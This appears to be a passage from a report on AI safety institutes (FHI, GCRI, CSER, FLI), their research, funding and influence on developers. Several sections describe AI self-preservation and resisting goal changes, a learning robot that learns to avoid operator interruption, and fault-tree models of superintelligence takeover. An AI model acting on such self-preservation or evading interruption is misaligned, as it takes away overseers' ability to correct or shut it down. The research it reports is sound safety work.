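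The EA Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises an objection that seems more damaging. Bostrom's arguments show that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but people who cite them tend to treat it as likely. Bostrom's paper describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim about logical possibility. Developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, so they aren't choosing goals at random. The thesis therefore removes one reason for complacency, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is.

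The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to help predict what such machines would do. It develops an idea of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Its premises are that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice this. It follows that many intelligent agents would pursue the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. The most obvious is survival, as MIRI's shutdown example illustrates. Another is keeping one's present goals. A machine built to count sand has a reason to stop programmers from making it plant trees instead, because the sand would then go uncounted. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

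The main objection to this thesis came from within FHI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that much of the field had wrongly assumed that advanced AI would be an agent with its own goals. He argued that companies could get most of the benefits from a collection of separate services, such as translation and chip design, none of which needs a goal beyond its task. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what happened with language models. Like Karnofsky's case for tools, Drexler's forecast has looked less accurate since developers began selling agents. But Drexler was right that the thesis depends on AI being an agent with goals. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal extends into the future, and designers have some choice about whether to build one.

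### Which learners tolerate an off switch

Learning agents do not always come to resist interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a joint paper for DeepMind and FHI, Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning methods let people interrupt a machine repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement, trying different actions and coming to prefer whichever earn the most reward. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that and its original task hasn't changed.

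Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Part of their solution is for the operator to interrupt the agent by temporarily taking over its choice of action, without changing its rewards or observations. If the operator sends a robot indoors this way, the move looks like the robot's own decision in the data it learns from.

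Whether this is enough depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard ones, both keep a score for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After every step they move the old score some way towards a new estimate:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the score of the best action available next)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the score of the action the agent actually takes next)

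Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A small example from the paper's proofs, pictured here as two rooms, shows the difference. In the front room, the robot earns 0.9 per step and nobody disturbs it. It can also go to the back room, where it earns 1 for the move and 1 for each step it stays, but the operator sometimes forces it to return to the front for a reward of 0. If γ is 0.5, staying in the front room is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. Going to the back room is worth 2 if nobody interferes, but less than 1.75 if the operator steps in at least half the time.

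A Q-learning robot scores the move to the back room as if it will then take the best action there, which is to stay, even when the operator forces it out. The score settles at 2, so the robot keeps going to the back room despite the interruptions. A Sarsa robot uses the action that actually came next, which is the forced one at least half the time. Its score for the move falls below 1.8, so it learns to stay in the front room, out of the operator's reach. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When the method updates a score, it uses a next action drawn from the robot's own preferences, even if the operator has imposed a different one.

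The proofs make the strong assumptions that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation and can always get from any situation to any other. Interruptions also can't be certain from the start, or the robot would never explore enough. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that no real computer could run, and offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligence would resist shutdown. They didn't know whether the property extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of keeping scores. Developers train language models with methods of this type. Like the indifferent agent in MIRI's shutdown problem, a safely interruptible agent doesn't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong thought that getting it to tidy up before an operator switched it off at 2 a.m. every night might take "a completely different solution".

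### A model of a race

Knowing how to build a safe machine doesn't help much if a developer skips the precautions in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Carl Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
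- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill decides the race. If it is small, cutting corners does.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. The three researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

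In one example, two bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 2) don't know either team's capability. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and winning now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

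If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team is unlikely to win without cutting safety. Each team therefore sets its safety level at half its capability, and the risk rises to 33%. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because the runner-up might drop every precaution to catch up. A lead of 0.3, for example, allows a safety level of 0.3. Close races are common, so the overall risk rises to 42%.

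Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as a rule that more information means more danger, but their own formulas don't quite bear it out. With milder enmity and a race that depends more on risk-taking, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
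| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The other results are less surprising. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects. They also point out that secrecy might undermine trust. This makes the model hard to apply, because developers now publish test scores with every new system, and hiding the scores would also hide them from regulators. The model doesn't include regulators, and each team considers only the race when setting its safety level. It shows how rational teams could end up in a disaster that none of them wants, but its percentages aren't estimates of real risk.

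### The governance team and the people who left

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program. Its researchers wrote about China's AI capabilities, lessons from the control of nuclear weapons, and a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extraordinary profits. FHI also hosted the workshop that led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Sandberg, it left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy.

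GovAI still does research and trains people for careers in the field. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 the organisation's most productive year for research. For 2026, GovAI planned a larger staff in Washington, new lines of research, and training for careers outside research and policy. Its stated audience is "decision-makers".

Other alumni went to work for developers. Ough writes of a whole generation of researchers and leaders, and his clearest example is Jan Leike. After a period at FHI, Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Ough says every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans, another FHI researcher, worked with two of its research scholars on a test of models' truthfulness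 that major developers still use.

Leike's career is a good example of influence through staff, but it's hard to say how much FHI contributed to it. In 2015 he was already publishing on ideal learning agents with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, so he might well have joined an AI developer without FHI's help. FHI gave him time to work on AI safety when few other employers would have, and that may have been its main contribution to the careers of many of its researchers.

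### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg writes more bluntly of "gradual suffocation". The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Staff had invented a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. More seriously, a donor offered during the pandemic to pay for FHI's COVID forecasters to cover the whole world, but the expansion never happened because accepting the money would have been too complicated.

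Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. In a statement, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it decided to close FHI after such a review. It also acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it didn't have the capacity to manage FHI.

FHI was also difficult to manage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly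 and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom believes it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and never found a good structure after it outgrew its early informality.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres had found an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of our time, but had turned against it. In the email Bostrom endorsed the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear that claim. He published the email himself with an apology that called it "disgusting", but he also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres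 and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, and some at FHI thought the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The email can't have started the trouble, since the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. It could still have influenced the final decision, which the faculty announced only months after the investigation ended. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had played no part, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. Hostility to FHI's ideas doesn't seem to be enough of an explanation either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions in a more conventional academic style, belonged to the same faculty and outlived FHI.

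To escape their dispute with the faculty, FHI's staff considered handing management to a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford altogether, but they valued the university's name and put off leaving. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. The chair of the faculty declined to speak to Ough, whose article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest funder. The public evidence best fits a long administrative quarrel, made worse by Bostrom's management and perhaps by the scandal, but the faculty has never given its version.

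## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study AI alongside many other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They have mostly examined AI developers from outside.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 to study catastrophic risks together, because reducing one can increase another. In one paper, for example, Baum asks whether a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would prevent more harm than it caused by making war more likely. Few others have worked this way. In its annual report for 2024, GCRI complained of a "siloed environment" that favoured work on single risks, though Baum took full responsibility for how small the institute had remained. Barrett moved to the US Department of Homeland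 Security in late 2024, which left Baum on his own, though Barrett stayed on as an adviser.

Since then Baum has written mostly about democracy. His series of articles for GCRI, which began in April 2025, covers political corruption, the decline of civic life in the United States, and how citizens organise. He still writes about AI, including a commentary in July 2026 on that summer's cybersecurity incidents. Baum bases his doubts about an imminent AI takeover partly on a 2024 paper in which he set out seven criteria for judging whether a language model could take over the world. The models of the time fell short on all seven. He also finds it plausible that language models are "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules of thumb with no general reasoning behind them. Developers have since replaced the models the paper assessed, so its criteria may now be more useful than its conclusion.

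### Counting the projects

The race model from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) implies that the number of competing teams matters, and so does how much they care who wins. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list all the real competitors, and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated this with a wider search and found 72 across 37 countries.

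The researchers searched the web, scholarly databases, earlier technical surveys, and the journal and conferences of the small research field known as AGI. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They included projects that were working towards AGI and had shown some public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a website update. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning groups to include them all.

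The researchers then read what each project had published and categorised it. On safety, they classed a project as active if it had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, moderate if it acknowledged the problem without working on it, and dismissive if it argued that the worry was mistaken. A fourth category covered projects that had published too little for the researchers to tell. Some cases took judgement. For example, they counted a project as active if it worked on safety but thought other people's fears were misguided.

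Because the search had changed, Fitzgerald and her co-authors also went back and recoded the projects that had existed in 2017:

| Engagement with safety | 2017 projects, original search | 2017 projects, wider search | 2020 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The apparent growth from 45 projects to 72 therefore comes almost entirely from better searching. Only a quarter of the projects were active on safety in 2020, about the same share as three years earlier.

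Fitzgerald and colleagues read the figures as a sign of widespread neglect, but acknowledge that some projects may work on safety without announcing it. This caveat is a large one because more than half the projects are in the unknown row. The 2017 survey had also found that companies were more likely than universities to be active on safety. By 2020 the difference was small on a looser measure that also counts moderate projects, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects qualifying, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

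A bigger limitation is that the table weights every project equally. A hobbyist's GitHub page counts as much as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four largest, and they were already working together on safety research. Studying those two closely would have revealed more than the totals about how careful the likely builders of AGI were. The survey did suggest that policymakers might concentrate on the larger projects, and it was right that companies would matter more than universities or armies. It found only nine projects with military connections, mostly through funding for basic research.

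### A fault tree for a superintelligence disaster

GCRI also tried to work out what would have to go wrong for artificial superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies the fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The catastrophe goes at the top, and the failures that could cause it branch out below. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough.

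In this tree, the disaster is an AI that keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent, gains the power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought most of them too uncertain, so the numbers in this table are invented. Each number assumes that the conditions above it hold.

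| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | 0.8 |
| Somebody builds an AI that can start the process | 0.5 |
| Attempts to contain it fail | 0.7 |
| Attempts to give it safe goals fail | see below |
| It doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe | 0.9 |

The five known numbers multiply to about 0.23. For the missing one, suppose designers can build safety measures into the AI before they launch it, and can also correct its goals while it is improving. Each effort has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either effort would be enough, the AI ends up with unsafe goals only when both fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes the overall risk about 6%. But if both efforts must succeed, the chance that at least one fails is 0.75, and the overall risk rises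 to about 17%.

Barrett and Baum didn't know which of these was right, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". In this example, two people could agree on every input probability and still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of three, because they disagree about what it takes to make an AI's goals safe. They can at least use a fault tree to find where they disagree.

It can also mislead someone who estimates each probability separately and then multiplies them. A careless developer is likely to do badly at both containment and goals, so treating the two failures as independent would understate the risk.

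Barrett and Baum intend the tree to help people compare ways of reducing the risk. They mark where five measures could act: review boards for dangerous research, more research on safety, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI (for instance, by allowing it only to answer questions), and other AIs that police it. In the invented example, halving the chance that containment fails would halve the total risk.

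The model covers one kind of disaster, leaving out people who use AI to build weapons and AI systems that do great harm without becoming superintelligent. Barrett and Baum also assumed that humanity's loss of control to a machine is not in itself a catastrophe. They did so because much of the literature did, and said they were not endorsing the assumption. Permanent loss of control could well count as an existential risk under the definition in the first section, even if everybody survived.

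The method hasn't been widely adopted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar chain, from a superintelligent AI through bioweapons and drones to human extinction. It concludes that people must act early, for example by halting development when models come close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research. It also notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control still seldom include concrete scenarios or risk models.

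### Who can change a company

GCRI's work on corporate governance is more directly about developers. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) identifies nine kinds of actor that can influence a company that builds AI. Three are inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six are outside it (partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media, and governments).

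Managers probably have the most direct influence. They can set the company's objectives, for example by keeping it out of contentious work such as policing, and they can publish ethical guidelines and create review procedures to put them into practice. They can also require documentation, such as a "model card" that describes what an AI system is for and how well it performs. Cihon and his co-authors warn that published principles may make a company appear to behave well when it does not.

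The other actors often influence companies through one another. Google withdrew from Project Maven after staff protests and media coverage. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped providing facial recognition to police forces because of pressure from nonprofits, the public and governments, as well as decisions by their own managers. A nonprofit such as GCRI can therefore influence a company by giving journalists or employees material to use, without persuading the chief executive directly. Such influence is harder to trace because each step adds people who could have acted without the nonprofit.

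The paper offers a sensible minimum test of success for efforts to improve AI governance. It divides the life of an AI system into four phases: design, testing, launch, and operation. An effort must change at least one of these phases to affect any actual AI system. A new ethics board that never alters a design or delays a launch would fail this test. The paper surveys options without judging which are feasible or desirable. It also originally claimed that corporate AI researchers publish more than academic ones. GCRI has since corrected this error, as academics publish substantially more.

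There is evidence of contact between GCRI and AI developers, but almost no public evidence that any of this research changed what a developer does. Baum reported that his two co-authors had met GCRI through its advising programme in 2020, and that Peter Cihon was at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Jonas Schuett was a policy research intern at DeepMind when summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Marek Rosa, who runs the Prague company GoodAI, commented on a draft of the 2020 survey, which lists GoodAI as one of its projects. The 2017 survey has been downloaded more than 7,000 times. No developer is known to have said that it tested, released or governed a model differently because of GCRI.

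### The centre in Cambridge

CSER has had more people than GCRI and the benefit of Cambridge University's name. It began in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. As Price later recalled in *The New York Times*, Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he and Tallinn launched the centre in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. In his book *Our Final Century*, Rees had given civilisation about an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback. Tallinn also invested his own money in DeepMind and Anthropic, independently of the centre.

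CSER was close to FHI from the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI to run it, and Nick Bostrom was one of its early advisers. GCRI is linked to CSER through Seth Baum, whom the World Economic Forum lists as a CSER affiliate. Barrett and Baum funded part of their work on the fault tree with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and thanked Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for comments.

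In 2016 some of CSER's AI work moved into a new sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley and £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Both centres now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third that develops AI. Unlike FHI, CSER has stayed open so far, helped by a university that was willing to build a larger institute around it. FHI spent its last years in a dispute with its own faculty.

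CSER's AI research has mostly been about the people and institutions around the technology. For example, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even when no race is under way. If a government hears often enough that a rival is about to win, it may cut corners to close a gap that doesn't exist. Their argument suggests one way that enmity between teams, which FHI's race model takes as given, might grow. Shahar Avin, another CSER researcher, helped develop a role-playing game in which participants run governments and AI companies through several years of progress, to see what they do under pressure.

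The centre worked most closely with developers on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI and a 2020 report about verifying developers' claims, both of which it wrote with OpenAI staff and many others. These reports are part of the history of release decisions and testing. There is about as little evidence that the research CSER did on its own influenced developers as there is for GCRI's, and no developer has publicly attributed a change in its practice to that CSER research.

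### Why AI workers can bargain

Haydn Belfield's 2020 paper on activism is perhaps CSER's most useful contribution to understanding how people influence AI developers. The details of his theory of bargaining power matter because they suggest when to expect that power to run out.

Belfield takes five factors from labour economics and asks whether each one favoured AI workers:

- The product. Google depends on the public choosing to use its services, so bad publicity hurts it. Palantir, which sells to a few large clients, has less to fear. This favoured the workers.
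- The structure of bargaining. Few technology workers belong to unions, and many have signed agreements that stop them from speaking out even after they leave. This favoured employers.
- The way the company works. It can't keep its research going with a skeleton crew. This favoured the workers.
- The labour market. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. This favoured the workers too, but new graduates were on their way.
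- Commitment to acting together. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought harmful, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Belfield thought commitment was fairly high.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had made much the same point in 2019. He said individual researchers had a lot of power because researchers were in short supply.

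The cases in the paper fit this reasonably well. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and KAIST soon promised not to work on such weapons. That November, 20,000 Google staff and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time employees. But the paper also mentions letters from staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce about work with US immigration and border agencies, and those disputes remained unresolved. Belfield mostly rates his five factors for AI workers as a whole rather than company by company, so they don't easily explain why similar workers won at one company but not another. The most likely explanation is that some companies had less to lose by giving in, as Google could drop Maven and carry on with its main business.

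The letter that more than 1,100 employees in the AI industry signed in July 2026 supports part of Belfield's analysis. He wasn't sure that a larger and younger workforce would still be willing to act together, and the letter is evidence that many are. But about 3,000 people signed the Maven letter at Google alone. Signing a letter is also much easier than leaving a well-paid job, and the bargaining theory depends on the threat to leave. To confirm the theory, somebody would have to show that managers changed a decision because they feared losing the people who signed.

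The letter may have helped persuade the chief executives who were calling for a slower pace by September, but this will be hard to show because they could also have been reacting to the Hugging Face attack in July, the prospect of regulation or their own fears.

The employees' position has also changed since 2020 in ways that make Belfield's theory harder to apply. A developer that slows its main product gives up far more than Google gave up with Maven, so staff who ask for this need much more bargaining power. Belfield expected competition from new graduates but didn't consider that AI systems might take over some of the work of the people who build them. If they do, a company could lose much of its staff and keep going, and staff would have less influence just when the systems were most dangerous. Either way, the letter isn't evidence of influence by CSER, because Belfield explained a power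 that AI workers already had.

### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, the sharpest criticism of the field from within. The paper is about how researchers study existential risk and who gets to decide what to do about it.

Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field. It combines three beliefs: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that the best future contains the largest total amount of well-being, and that protecting the very long-term future matters more than almost anything else. Few people hold all three. Yet Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the failure to reach humanity's potential, which techno-utopians take to be a vast civilisation of technologically enhanced beings. On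 this view, a stable, comfortable world that never built such a civilisation could count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argued that researchers had confused the question of how humanity might die out, which nearly everyone cares about, with the much more contested question of which future is best.

Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach could be dangerous, because almost any measure can seem justified if the stakes are nearly infinite. Bostrom, for instance, had discussed whether extremely intrusive worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. He presented this as a possibility to weigh, not a proposal, but Cremer and Kemp worried that governments would find such arguments convenient. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of ideal futures, borrow better methods from established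 work on risk, and recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. They also thought that everyone should be able to take part in decisions about risks they all face.

Their account of how the paper came about attracted as much attention as its argument. In a post on the EA Forum, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish, and that some colleagues had feared funders would turn against them and their institutions. The fear was understandable because the field relied heavily on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn for money. Outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance came from fear and how much from reviewers who thought the paper was weak.

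Defenders of the field can answer the main argument fairly well. People can oppose extinction without being utilitarians or wanting to transcend humanity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had already given several other reasons in *The Precipice* (2020), including what people owe to the generations who built civilisation. Avoiding a disaster that could kill everyone alive today is also worth a great deal, even to someone who doesn't count future people. Baum had made a related argument in 2015, that researchers should appeal to what decision-makers care about instead of relying on theories about the far future.

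This reply shows that the work can be justified without techno-utopian premises, but not that those premises had no effect on which risks received money and attention. The proposal to democratise decisions is harder to assess than the criticism. Future generations can't vote, and present voters may care too little about them, but a small group of experts and donors can't claim to represent future generations either, and it has interests of its own. Baum's recent turn to mass campaigns brings him closer to Cremer and Kemp than he was in 2021, and MIRI has also moved closer to them by deciding to appeal to the public.

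Kemp, at least, kept his place in the field. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024) still lists him at CSER, alongside two colleagues. He was already an established researcher there when he published his criticism, so his case is weak evidence of what a junior critic on a short contract would have risked.

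## The Future of Life Institute's conferences, grants and open letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does little research of its own and has mostly tried to influence developers through conferences, grants and open letters. Five people launched it at MIT in May 2014: the physicist Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. FLI's *Our people* lists the same five as its board today. FLI has always had some ties to the industry it criticises, as Krakovna later became a safety researcher at DeepMind and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

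Two gifts have paid for most of the work of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Elon Musk gave $10 million for its first research grants in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a much larger, unconditional gift in 2021. FLI's *Finances* describes Buterin as "our largest donor by far" but gives no sum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups, puts the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, though FLI may have sold it for more or less than that.

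Ordinary fundraising brings in little by comparison. In 2024 FLI spent about $17 million and took in $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of its *Finances*. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* show that nearly all of that year's revenue, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity with FLI's executive director on its board. FLI describes the money that covered its costs as an endowment, so the foundation probably holds what remains of Buterin's gift.

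FLI refuses donations from companies that are trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also says Buterin has no role in its decisions. FLI has enough money to risk annoying developers and donors, while GCRI, for example, doesn't.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

About 80 people attended FLI's first major event, a conference in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. One session was about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk gave talks, and Legg sat on the panel with Yudkowsky.

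In the open letter that followed, the signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of research questions in computer science, law and economics. Signing did not require them to spend or delay anything. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes DeepMind's three founders, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever of Google, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

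Developers published more safety research afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out the following year, as did the paper on interruptible agents by Orseau and Armstrong, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference. But DeepMind's founders had helped to organise that conference, and Hassabis had already spoken at an FHI conference in 2011, so FLI can't have converted them there. FLI probably made it more respectable for other researchers to discuss AI safety.

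The best evidence of the letter's influence concerns a government funder. According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell pressed for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for research proposals.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk credited the letter with prompting him to pledge the $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said. By the end of the year, he and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI.

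About 300 teams applied for grants, asking for some $100 million between them, as Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and in July FLI chose 37. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the first round at about $7 million, with $4 million of the programme held back for the areas that turned out to be most promising. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower total of $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The projects included:

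- a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy, run by FHI and CSER, for which FLI set aside $1.5 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*;
- research by Russell, who received about $340,000 from FLI, by Open Philanthropy's account;
- a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control";
- MIRI's work on toy models of corrigible agents;
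- GCRI's fault tree for a superintelligence disaster.

The smallest grant was $20,000. FLI funded people at four of the other organisations, as well as Russell, who founded the fifth a year later. Any influence FLI had through these grants is hard to separate from the influence of those organisations.

Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers by the time Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme, about a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done something similar anyway, and some of the six policy projects might also have found other money. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics might describe work they already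 planned as safety research.

These judgements are rough. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the programme, its main reviewer helped FLI run it, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. The reviewers also admitted they hadn't examined the projects in depth. Still, they were fairly strict with themselves, estimating that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. They thought FLI might have paid for some of those anyway by cutting other grants.

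The programme placed no requirements on developers, so any effect on them must have come through people. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. The reviewers thought the experience might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but they weren't confident.

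Paul Christiano, who won one of the grants, later worked at OpenAI. In 2017 he, Amodei, Legg, Jan Leike and two others published an early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is the most impressive connection between FLI's early work and developer practice, but it also shows why such connections are weak evidence of FLI's influence, since Christiano and Legg were both working on AI safety or worrying about it before FLI existed.

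### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a larger gathering at Asilomar, California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes two days of presentations by the grant winners, then two and a half days of general discussion. Before the meeting, FLI had searched earlier reports and collected their proposals for how people should develop AI. Participants revised the proposals in small groups and voted on them, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

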